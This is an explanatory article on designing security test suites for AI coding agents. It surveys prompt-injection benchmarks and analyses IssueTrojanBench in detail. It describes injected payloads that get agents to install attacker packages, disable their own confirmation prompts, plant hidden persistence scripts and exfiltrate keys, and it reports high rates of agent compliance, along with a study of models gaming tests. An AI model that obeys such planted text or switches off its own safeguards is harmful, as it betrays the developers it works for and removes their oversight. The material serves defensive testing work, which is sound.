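# Building test suites for the security of AI agents: attack categories, delivery vectors and perturbations

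## What these test suites examine

A security test suite for AI agents is a set of ordinary tasks in which someone has planted a harmful instruction. The tester gives each task to an agent and records whether the agent carries out the planted instruction. Such suites exist for agents that manage email, bank accounts and travel bookings. Coding agents are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code with little supervision. They are a harder case than most because they often work on a developer's own machine, read a lot of text written by strangers, and can run almost any command the developer could.

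### How a coding agent works

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the arrival of these assistants to 2024. Earlier products completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window, and a person had to apply their suggestions. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor make the changes themselves.

Each of these products has a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness around it. Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's product handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current permissions and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a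 tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a file or run a command. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model makes no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and by the end most of the prompt may be file contents and command output that the user has never looked at.

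Guardrails control whether an agent's tool calls take effect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission. By default, Codex can write only inside the project folder and has no network access. Requests to exceed these limits go to the user or, in some setups, to a reviewing model. The model reviews only actions that already require approval, and actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which the user approves file edits and shell commands, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start in automatic mode.

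These settings can affect a test result as much as the model does. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to send a file to an outside server. On a default Codex installation, the upload fails unless someone approves the connection, even if the model produced exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a different network policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations and requires approval only for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that never contains the real GitHub credential, because a proxy outside the sandbox checks each interaction and then attaches the credential. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that outside services the user connects have to enforce their own limits. A test score therefore applies to one configuration, meaning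 specific versions of the harness, model and settings.

### Why planted text can steer an agent

The model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a third-party web page as one sequence of text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which take different inputs through separate interfaces. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares it to older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

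In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction. Databases had a comparable problem, which engineers solved by making the database handle submitted text as data whatever it contains. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. A model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

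Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item carries a role, such as system, developer or user, that indicates how much weight the model should give it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers evidence that these labels guarantee little. It describes probes, small classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a passage. Text written in the style of a privileged role registered as that role, whatever its label. The measured confusion correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

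Coding agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find in files, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not help. A developer who asks for a fix to a reported bug wants the agent to read the report and act on it, and Claude Code is designed to load a file of project instructions at the start of each session. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. They found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing this kind of input, then fail on tasks that need it.

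### Separating injection from other failures

An agent can also do damage without any planted text. A user may ask outright for something harmful, and the test is then whether the agent refuses. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes a group of "aggressive" tasks for this purpose. An agent may also write insecure code by accident, with no attacker involved, for instance by failing to check what a visitor types into a form.

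Agent injection suites mainly test indirect prompt injection, in which the user's request is innocent but a third party has planted an instruction in material the agent reads while carrying it out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes indirect from direct prompt injection by whether the malicious text is in an outside source, such as a web page or email, or in the prompt that a malicious user types.

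Maloyan and Namiot list backdoors and vulnerable code among the things an attacker may want. A flaw that an attacker requested can look just like one the agent would have written unprompted, and testers can tell them apart only by running the same task without the text the attacker planted.

### One test case, taken apart

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an issue (a bug report on the project's public page) about a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday. A stranger has commented on the issue, asking the agent to send a file of access keys to an outside server.

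The user's task, a repair, should look like normal work and give no hint of the attack. *Trojan Horse* (2026) presents TrojanBench, a suite whose tasks come from the issues and commit history of real projects. No task text mentions the planted material.

The comment is the delivery vector, the channel that carries the attack to the agent. It has to be somewhere an outsider could actually write. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) planted instructions in the body of product and doctor reviews and left the reviewer's name and rating alone. The agent also has to reach the text. If the agent in the calendar example never opens the comments, the run doesn't test its resistance to the attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recorded the sequence of tool calls that solves each task and used it to put the planted text where the agent would look.

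The payload is the planted instruction together with the action it asks for, here the theft of the keys. A badly made payload can make an agent look more secure than it is. Zhan and colleagues generated their attacker instructions with GPT-4 and found that about 30% lacked some detail the tool required, so an agent would have had to stop and ask for it. The test would have counted this as resistance, so they rewrote those instructions by hand. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further safeguard in AgentDojo, in which testers give the agent the attacker's task as an open request from the user. If the agent cannot do the task even then, its failure to do it during an attack is not evidence of resistance.

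The tests run on an isolated machine with fake keys. Isolation was especially strict in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models that game their tests. Each agent ran in a disposable container (a sealed-off environment), under an account without special privileges, with the network blocked and the files read-only. An injection suite can't make its files read-only, because the agent must be able to edit them to do its task. Blocking the network also prevents stolen data from leaving the machine, so the tester needs a stand-in server inside the sealed environment to record the attempted theft.

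A success check then determines the outcome. In the example, a small program searches the stand-in server's log for the fake keys. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred fixed checks like this to a second language model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The agent should not be able to see the check. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a general benchmark for coding agents, adds its grading material to the container only after the agent has finished.

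The last case is the benign control, which is the same issue with no planted comment. Testers use it to check whether the agent can fix the weekday at all and whether it raises an alarm when there is nothing to find. Suites vary considerably in how many controls they keep. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces SWEADV, which stores the original harmless issue beside each of its 750 adversarial versions. ClawTrojan, the suite in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026), has 339 attack samples but only 23 clean or borderline controls, so a single false alarm moves its false-alarm rate by more than four percentage points.

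### The attack success rate

Suites usually report their results as an attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{runs in which the attack met the success check}}{\text{all runs counted}}$$

An attack's measured success rate depends on how outputs and attempts are counted. Zhan and colleagues computed one rate over all outputs and another over valid outputs only, because some of the models they tested often produced garbled output that was neither a success nor a refusal. If 1,000 runs yield 600 valid outputs and 150 successful attacks, the rate is 15% over all outputs and 25% over valid ones. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes tried several attacks on each case and counted a success if any of them worked, which comes closer to an attacker who picks the best attack for each target.

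An attacker needs to succeed only once, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues that a plain percentage obscures this. It proposes estimating $p$, the probability that a given attack works, and treating $1/p$ as the number of attempts the attacker must make. At $p = 0.05$, that is 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, which is well short of the near certainty the paper claims. Reaching 95% takes 59 attempts.

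### From the first descriptions to tests of real products

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 received a text to translate and instead followed an order inside the text. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Willison hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 thought this would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the existing kind of model. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) studied attacks in which the user typed the malicious text, either to replace the model's task or to extract its hidden instructions.

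*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that come from outside the conversation. The paper demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and it already listed code repositories among the places where an attacker could leave instructions. The demonstrations showed that such attacks could work but did not measure how often.

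InjecAgent (Zhan et al., March 2024) measured how often agents carry out instructions planted in the text their tools return. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, and ran them on 30 agents. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out the attack in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase reinforced the planted instruction. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use carried out the attack in about 7%. The tools were simulated. Each case began as if the agent had already made the right tool call and received the planted text, and the test measured only what the agent did next. This method takes few resources and guarantees that the agent receives the attack, but it leaves out the planning and searching that make up most of a real session.

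AgentDojo, released in June 2024, tested agents in four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency) whose data changed as the agents acted. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal from the same setting, which made 629 cases. Models at the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, and researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports a run on 13 models.

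In Agent Security Bench (October 2024), Zhang and colleagues tested a broad range of attacks: planted text in tool responses, tampered user prompts, poisoned memory and backdoors in the system prompt. The tests spanned ten scenarios and over 400 tools. The most effective attack type reached an average success rate of 84.30%, but under the strong assumption that the attacker can add malicious tools to the agent's own toolkit. A run counted as a success once the agent had used those tools. Researchers have since found defects in both AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

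All three 2024 suites tested models in research harnesses, so their scores could not show which attacks Cursor's approval steps or Codex's sandbox would have stopped. In 2025 testers began to run the commercial products directly. AIShellJack planted instructions in the rules files that coding editors read as project settings. Maloyan and Namiot report that it used 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and that success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Their review is a weak second-hand source (it counts 42 attack techniques in the abstract and 31 in the introduction), but the range is far above what InjecAgent had found for GPT-4 without the stock phrase.

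The 2026 suites also made the test environments more realistic. Each TrojanBench case is a complete working repository, with tests and documentation, that the tester can mount as the agent's project folder. SWEADV contains five attack versions of each of 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. ClawTrojan divides its samples into 1,672 annotated steps, each with a runnable environment, so that a tester can follow an attack through a longer task. IssueTrojanBench, which delivers its attacks through issues, is another of these suites.

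## IssueTrojanBench, a published suite from start to finish

*IssueTrojanBench* (2026), by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, measures what commercial coding agents do when a developer asks them to fix an issue that contains a malicious request. It tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop (the desktop version of OpenAI's agent) with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In 66.5% of runs, the malicious request got past the guardrails of both the product and the model.

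### Six issues become 696 variants

The seed cases were six ordinary issues from two open-source Python libraries, SymPy for symbolic mathematics and requests for fetching data over the web. Singh and colleagues combined these issues with four categories of attack.

In the supply-chain payload, the attacker asks the agent to install a package that the attacker controls. The package has a name similar to those of real packages in the project, and the attacker presents it in the issue as necessary for the repair. In the configuration payload, the attacker asks the agent to edit the files that hold its own instructions and settings, so that it stops asking the user to confirm risky commands. In the persistence payload, the attacker asks for a hidden script that is disguised as a test-validation tool and contacts the attacker's server. In the resource-exhaustion payload, the attacker asks for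 a diagnostic script that starts 10,000 or more threads at once, which can freeze a machine.

A developer might have good reasons to want a new package, a settings change, a validation script or a stress test, so the agent can't refuse all such requests. It has to notice when a particular request is bad or came from someone with no authority to make it.

The payloads reached the agent through six delivery vectors: the issue body, an issue comment, a PDF, an external website, a source code comment, and an image's alt-text (a written description for people who can't see the image). The issue body and comments enter the prompt when the agent reads the issue, but the agent has to open the PDF, website or source file before the contents can affect it.

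Singh and colleagues then perturbed the payloads. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, one of several posts about the paper on a site devoted to Codex, lists five kinds of change:

- position: the payload stood at the top, middle or bottom of the text
- language: the payload was in Mandarin
- visibility: a person viewing the page would not see the payload, but the agent still received it
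- emphasis: the payload was in capital letters
- size: the payload was in type too small to read

Six seeds, four attack categories and six delivery vectors make 144 combinations. Perturbed copies bring the total to 696 variants, or 29 for each pairing of a seed with an attack category. Six configurations ran every variant once, for 4,176 runs. The developer's request to the agent was the same throughout, according to *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the paper's entry in Promptfoo's catalogue of language-model security research.

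### Which models ran in which product

Summaries of the paper differ on the six configurations. Vaughan's September post lists Claude Code with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026), an August post on the same site, lists Cursor with only GPT-5.4, and the July post lists Cursor with only GPT-5.3 Codex.

The published averages fit a different arrangement, with two models in Codex Desktop, three in Cursor and one in Claude Code. *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, supports this arrangement. It gives separate Cursor results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, so the missing figure for GPT-5.4 can be calculated from the Cursor average.

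| Product | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Desktop | 84.8% | 73.6% | not run | 79.2% |
| Cursor | 84.8% | 73.6% | 41.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Code | not run | not run | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Ranking the products by their average scores is misleading because they ran different models, and the table shows that each model scored the same in every product that ran it. If Claude Code had also run GPT-5.4, and the model had scored the same 73.6% as elsewhere, Claude Code's average would have been about 57%.

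### Which attacks got through

The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs. Supply-chain attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time, configuration attacks 84.7%, persistence attacks 59.8% and resource exhaustion 24.9%.

Hyrax's explanation for the first figure is that installing packages is routine work, so one more prerequisite in a bug report doesn't stand out. GPT-5.3 Codex complied with every such request. Resource exhaustion attacks may have succeeded so rarely because thousands of threads are harder to pass off as part of a small repair.

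Sonnet 4.6 accounts for much of the spread between categories. Vaughan's post of August 27 reports that it blocked every persistence and resource-exhaustion attack but accepted 83.3% of supply-chain attacks and 69.4% of configuration attacks. Singh and colleagues describe this as selective, "risk-aware" blocking of high-impact actions. That description seems generous for configuration attacks, because an agent that turns off its own confirmation prompts removes a barrier to the actions Sonnet 4.6 refused.

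(Those four category rates average 38.2%, not the 41.1% reported for Sonnet 4.6 overall. They probably cover only the 36 unperturbed cases in each category, since 30 and 25 out of 36 give exactly 83.3% and 69.4%.)

Payloads succeeded at the same rate, 72.2%, through five of the six delivery vectors, and at 16.7% through the sixth, alt-text. The extra step of opening a PDF or following a link did not make the payload less effective.

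The perturbations had no measurable effect. Payloads in Mandarin, capitals or tiny type worked as well as plain ones, and payloads invisible to a person worked as well as visible ones. A developer who reviews an issue before handing it to an agent would therefore miss some attacks that are just as effective. But none of these changes altered the request or its cover story, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of a different cover story.

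### A pattern in the totals

Five delivery vectors have identical success rates, and one model has identical scores in different products. This is odd because agents' results usually vary somewhat from run to run. The published figures could be reproduced if, for any given model, seed and attack category, every variant outside alt-text had the same outcome, whatever the product, vector or perturbation. The table shows how many of the six seeds would have led to a successful attack in that case.

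| Attack category | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Configuration | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Persistence | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Resource exhaustion | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The successes add up to 52 of 72, or 72.2%, which is the rate for each of the five vectors. For alt-text, the pattern holds only if supply-chain attacks on the two OpenAI models were the only ones that succeeded, which gives 12 of 72, or 16.7%. If 26 of the 29 variants of each seed and attack used the five other vectors and three used alt-text, the total is exactly 2,776, and the rates for all four categories and all three models also match the published ones.

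This is a reconstruction from published percentages. Another pattern could in principle give the same totals, but so many of them are unlikely to match this one by coincidence. If the reconstruction is right, the 4,176 runs contain far fewer than 4,176 independent results. The lack of a perturbation effect would also be more striking, because no perturbation would have changed a single outcome. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check whether the agents really are that uniform.

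### What stopped the other 1,400 runs

Singh and colleagues looked at why each of the remaining 1,400 attacks failed. Vaughan's post of August 6 reports that the harness blocked none of them and that the model explicitly refused the request in 1,160 runs (82.9%). In the other 240 (17.1%), the model ignored the payload because it treated the text's source as untrusted.

Hyrax attributes the 17.1% to the harness, but in its own account the model judges the source. The paper's abstract also attributes rejection "almost entirely" to the models, which would be a strange way to describe a share of 82.9%.

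The models seem to have distrusted only alt-text. By the reconstruction above, 432 runs used alt-text, and the attack failed in 360 of them. If the models had refused alt-text payloads only as often as they refused the others, 120 of those attacks would have failed. The other 240 failures match the number of runs that Singh and colleagues attribute to distrust of the source.

This helps to choose between explanations for the low alt-text score. Vaughan's September post suggests that many products strip or shorten alt-text before the model receives it, but in that case the model would have had nothing to reject. Hyrax says that Sonnet 4.6 occasionally treats alt-text as low-authority material. But Sonnet 4.6 ran in only two of the six configurations. Its roughly 144 alt-text runs are too few to produce 240 rejections, so the OpenAI models must have rejected alt-text too.

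The zero for the harness depends on which guardrails were on. In an August 6 post, Vaughan says the products ran in autonomous mode, so no approval step could stop a command. Vaughan argues that Codex's command-line version, which the suite did not cover, would do much better at its default settings, which cut off network access. That is plausible for supply-chain attacks, but Vaughan concedes that no independent benchmark has confirmed it.

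There is also some evidence that the harness can change what a model does. The same post cites *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), in which one model detected an attack in one harness but installed the malicious package in another. The identical scores in Singh and colleagues' experiment may therefore not hold for other attacks or harnesses.

### Marking untrusted text

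Singh and colleagues also tested a defence called spotlighting, in which the harness puts markers around text from outside sources to label it as untrusted data for the model. They found that the markers "failed to stop payload execution".

The markers may influence the model as little as role labels do. A marker around the whole issue also can't distinguish the wanted request to repair the bug from the unwanted one to install the package.

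The paper recommends "architectural separation rather than prompt-level mitigation", which means limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text instead of relying on the model to recognise a bad request. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the markers, but it offers less support for architectural separation because none of its configurations tested a strict form of it.

### Stated limits and newer models

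According to Promptfoo's summary of the threats to validity that Singh and colleagues discuss, the findings are limited to two repositories, perturbations the researchers generated themselves, the agent versions they ran and one task prompt. Promptfoo adds that the 66.5% figure does not describe a representative set of real issues, and advises anyone testing a defence to use other repositories and independently chosen issues.

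Using only two projects could affect the results a good deal. Both are widely used Python libraries, where installing an extra package is normal. The same request might look much stranger in a project with a short list of approved dependencies. Using a single prompt is also a limitation, because a developer who told the agent to change only the faulty function would give it a clearer reason to refuse the rest.

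The attacks were also fixed in advance. Vaughan's September post points out that a real attacker could revise the wording after a failed attempt. The suite may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could do to Sonnet 4.6, which blocked more than half of the suite's attacks.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family was already current when the paper appeared in July 2026, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31. By November, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on GitHub, tested Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 as the most current models. Changing the model in Cursor alone moved the penetration rate by almost 44 percentage points, so the 2026 scores are a poor guide to how the same products would perform with their current models.

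## Choosing the attacker and the harmful actions to test

IssueTrojanBench assumed one kind of attacker, a stranger whose text reaches the agent through an issue or something attached to it, and tested four kinds of harm. Anyone building a new suite has to choose the attacker and the harms before writing payloads. The choice of attacker comes first because some harms and delivery vectors only make sense for some attackers.

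### Writing down the threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides its threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, plus assumptions about the system under attack. For a coding agent, the builder needs to write down who can place text, whose agent reads it, what the attacker knows and what the user has authorised.

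Maloyan and Namiot describe three levels of attacker. A content injector can post issues, code comments, web pages and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). A tool publisher can also release add-ons for agents, such as tools or skills (packaged instructions). A network attacker can also intercept traffic between the agent and its tools. None of them can edit the agent's standing instructions, or reach the user's machine except through the agent. Far more people can post an issue than can intercept network traffic, so a single score across all three levels would be hard to interpret.

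A low-level attacker can still gain a lot of authority. Many projects run an agent automatically when someone opens a pull request. *GitInject* (2026) describes how such a setup can load a configuration file from the pull request, so the agent treats a stranger's text as trusted project guidance. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for this kind of automation. The threat model should therefore record both who wrote a text and how much trust the harness gives it.

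The builder also has to specify whether the user is innocent or malicious. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate task sets for attacks by a third party and attacks by the user. Claude Code was more vulnerable to malicious users, while agents built on Google's Gemini models resisted them better, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

Siu and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the agent's tools and perhaps its standing instructions, but usually not the operator's exact security rules. A test can easily give the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* explains that SWEADV's builders used the official fix for each bug to find the code to target. A real attacker who posts an issue would not have that fix, although a skilled one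 might guess where the repair will go.

The user's request also matters because it affects what the agent reads. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests four common requests. A request to install and build a project leads the agent to a planted configuration file, and requests about tests lead it to a planted test file. The study also collected 635 real prompts from screenshots on social media to capture the different ways developers phrase their requests.

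### The same sentence as a request and as an attack

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." Sending the report is what the user wanted if they asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. But if they asked for a summary, the sentence is part of the material to summarise, and an agent that sends the report has followed an instruction nobody authorised.

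Siu and colleagues make this precise by judging each action against its context at that moment. The context has six parts: what the user asked for, the record of actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the set of sources allowed to give orders, and a map of which source may access what. The same action can therefore be a security failure in one run and not in another, as in the report example, where only the user's request differs.

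A defence in real use has to infer much of this context, but a test builder knows which actions the user authorised, because the builder wrote the user's request and planted the payload.

A later position paper by Siu, He and colleagues (2026), *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argues that existing benchmarks don't account for context. One author came up with a legitimate version of each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a suite for browser agents. For example, adding an outsider to a project as an owner is an attack in WASP, but it could be how a team brings in a new technical lead. Some of the other versions are far-fetched, such as one in which a user forwards a security code to a "trusted partner".

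The criticism applies more to defences than to the benchmarks. A filter that reads only the text of an instruction can't tell an attack from a legitimate request. AgentDojo does supply context, because its user asked for something else and the instruction came from a tool's output. But the finding does show that a control is missing. Alongside each attack, a suite could include a case in which the user openly asks for the same action. If an agent refuses in both cases, it has avoided the attack by becoming less useful.

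### Dividing attacks into categories

Most suites group attacks by harm. Computer security traditionally divides harms into failures of confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't have it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping systems usable). *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a suite for agents that operate a desktop computer, ties each of its 24 attacker goals to one of these. Harm categories show an operator what is at stake, but three are too few for coding agents, because integrity alone covers a deleted line of text, a malicious package and a disabled confirmation prompt.

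*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks more finely for agents that work through a command line. Of its 56 attacks, 11 steal data, 13 tamper with data, 12 gain extra privileges, 10 corrupt the system or bypass its safeguards, and 10 target the software supply chain. Chen and colleagues derive more than 300 risk categories from over 60 policies and regulations, including the EU AI Act. Such detail suits a company that has to demonstrate compliance, but their 3,876 attack tasks average at most about 13 per category, and those are spread over 14 domains.

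Siu and colleagues instead divide attacks by the security property they break. Source authorisation requires instructions to come from someone entitled to give them. Task alignment requires the agent to pursue an authorised goal, and action alignment requires each step to serve that goal. Data isolation requires information to stay within its permission boundaries. This scheme separates indirect injection well from a malicious user or an agent that strays from its task, which call for different defences. It is less useful to a builder whose suite contains only indirect injection, because every successful attack in that suite breaks source authorisation.

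Documented incidents are a third basis. Maloyan and Namiot list vulnerabilities with entries in the public CVE catalogue, including credential theft through Roo Code and unauthorised commands in the command-line version of Codex. In one case, planted text could make GitHub Copilot change its own settings so that it stopped asking for confirmation. An incident proves that an attack is possible in a real product, but it goes out of date quickly. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw in August 2025, so replaying that attack exactly would mostly test the fix. Maloyan and Namiot add that published attacks may be a biased sample, because capable attackers may never reveal theirs.

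These approaches work best together. Harm is the most useful basis for categories, security properties help decide which cases belong in the suite, and incidents show whether a chosen harm is realistic. For instance, IssueTrojanBench's configuration category covers the same harm as the Copilot flaw without depending on that bug.

Maloyan and Namiot's own taxonomy, from January 2026, leaves harm out. It labels each attack in three ways:

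- delivery vector: direct, indirect or protocol-level (through the connection between the agent and its tools)
- modality: text, semantic (relying on what code or context implies, with no open command) or multimodal (images, audio or video)
- propagation: single-shot, persistent or viral

The labels overlap, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge. A malicious tool description is a protocol-level attack and usually a semantic one, and a planted rules file may also become persistent by changing the agent's settings. The taxonomy is better for describing the parts of an attack than for sorting attacks into separate groups. A separate list covers harm, with five attacker objectives: data theft, code injection, privilege escalation, denial of service and persistence. Since persistence is also a form of propagation, a builder who used both lists would record it twice. The taxonomy comes from a literature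 review with no experiments of its own, so it offers no direct evidence that its categories predict which attacks succeed.

### Tests for a good category

A category of harmful action is worth separating if it needs a different defence from the others. For example, limits on network access can stop an agent from sending out stolen keys but not from making a malicious change to the project's code. INFUSE's category for system corruption and safety bypass is too broad by this standard, because it combines disabled safeguards, persistence and backdoors. Locking the agent's settings file would help keep safeguards on but would not prevent a backdoor in the code, so an operator could not tell from a high score for the category what to fix.

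The result also has to be observable. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a suite of 35 attacks and 10 benign controls for coding agents, has a separate check for each of its categories. For data theft, it plants fake secrets and looks for them in the agent's output and tool calls. For code execution, it looks for a unique marker in the record of commands. For persistence, it compares digital fingerprints of the files before and after the run. This last check flags any change to certain files, including the list of packages a project needs, so a legitimate fix that added a package could count as an attack. Task deviation, a category in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, is even harder to check. The agent keeps working on the user's task but alters the plan or result to follow a hidden rule, and recognising that may require judging why the agent chose a plan.

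Finally, the category needs a harmless stand-in, so that a successful attack does no damage. *RepoGuardBench* uses five inert attack goals, and Promptfoo recommends inert packages to anyone repeating IssueTrojanBench. But a stand-in can be too harmless to show whether an agent would take the real action. In one example from *AgentSecBench* (2026), the planted text is an instruction to print a meaningless marker. An agent that prints it has followed an unauthorised instruction, but it might still have refused to send out a password. Realistic fake credentials are a better test of data theft.

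For a coding agent, these tests might lead to the following categories.

| Category | Defence aimed at it | Observable result | Harmless stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Limits on network access | Fake secret in an outgoing request | Worthless keys and a local server |
| Malicious package | List of approved packages | Installation request in the log | Empty package in a private registry |
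| Weakened guardrails | Settings the agent can't edit | Altered setting | Disposable copy of the settings |
| Persistence | Protected startup files | New or altered startup file | Script that does nothing |
| Resource exhaustion | Limits on processes and memory | Number of processes started | Small, capped number of processes |

### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Two payloads that aim at the same harm can still need different defences. Chang and colleagues (November 2026) classify each attack along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They consider the planted instruction, the user's task and the system that reads the instruction, so the same instruction can get different labels in different settings.

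| Dimension | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system's policy trusts the source | Untrusted / trusted |
| Fragmentation | Whether one planted text holds the whole attack | Single-payload / multi-payload |
| Presentation visibility | Whether the user's normal view shows the text | Visible / hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Whether a reviewer could understand the text without translating or decoding it | Directly interpretable / transformation required |
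| Conditionality | Whether the attack waits for a stated condition | Unconditional / conditional |
| Agent state modification | Whether the attack aims to change memory, skills or settings that later tasks will use | Non agent modifying / agent modifying |
| Topic relation | Whether the attack concerns the subject of the user's task | Off-topic / on-topic |
| Intended effect | Whether the attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Tool-selection / content-only |
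| Original-task completion | Whether the attacker wants the user's task to fail or succeed | Task disrupting / task preserving |

Chang and colleagues admit a dimension only if no other dimension fully expresses the distinction and a change of category materially affects defences. The change might affect whether an existing defence can address the attack, what the defence must observe, where it must intervene or what it must assume. Agent state modification qualifies because a defence that restricts what untrusted text can do in one session may fail once the agent has saved a malicious rule. In a later session, the agent can load that rule as its own trusted memory.

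The labels describe what the attacker intends, so they don't change between runs. An attack meant to leave the user's task intact is labeled "task preserving" even if a weak agent fails the task.

This taxonomy doesn't classify attacks by harm either. A payload that steals keys and one that deletes backups could have the same nine labels. Several of the nine dimensions, such as visibility and fragmentation, describe how the text arrives or reads more than what the agent is told to do. A builder therefore needs harm categories in addition to the nine dimensions.

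Chang and colleagues tried the taxonomy on six published vulnerabilities in real products, which they picked for their variety:

- An issue in a public GitHub project led an agent to publish information from private projects while it dealt with the issue.
- Invisible text in a legitimate skill that the user had installed directed Claude to run an attacker's command. This was the only trusted source among the six.
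- An instruction in a spreadsheet made an agent produce text that caused the terminal program displaying it to send data out. The agent needed no extra tool call.
- A PDF of setup instructions got Claude to run a destructive command in encoded form after it had rejected the plain version.
- A document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to save a malicious rule in its memory once the user had answered a follow-up question.
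- Two web pages each supplied half of an attack that made the coding agent Devin expose its files to the internet.

Together, the six cases include both categories of every dimension, so no category is merely theoretical. They can't show how common each category is.

### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues applied the same labels to nine existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP. Most attacks were visible, unconditional, written in plain language, contained in a single payload and not aimed at the agent's stored state. Attacks that were hidden, conditional, spread across several payloads or aimed at the agent's stored state came mainly from benchmarks built to study them.

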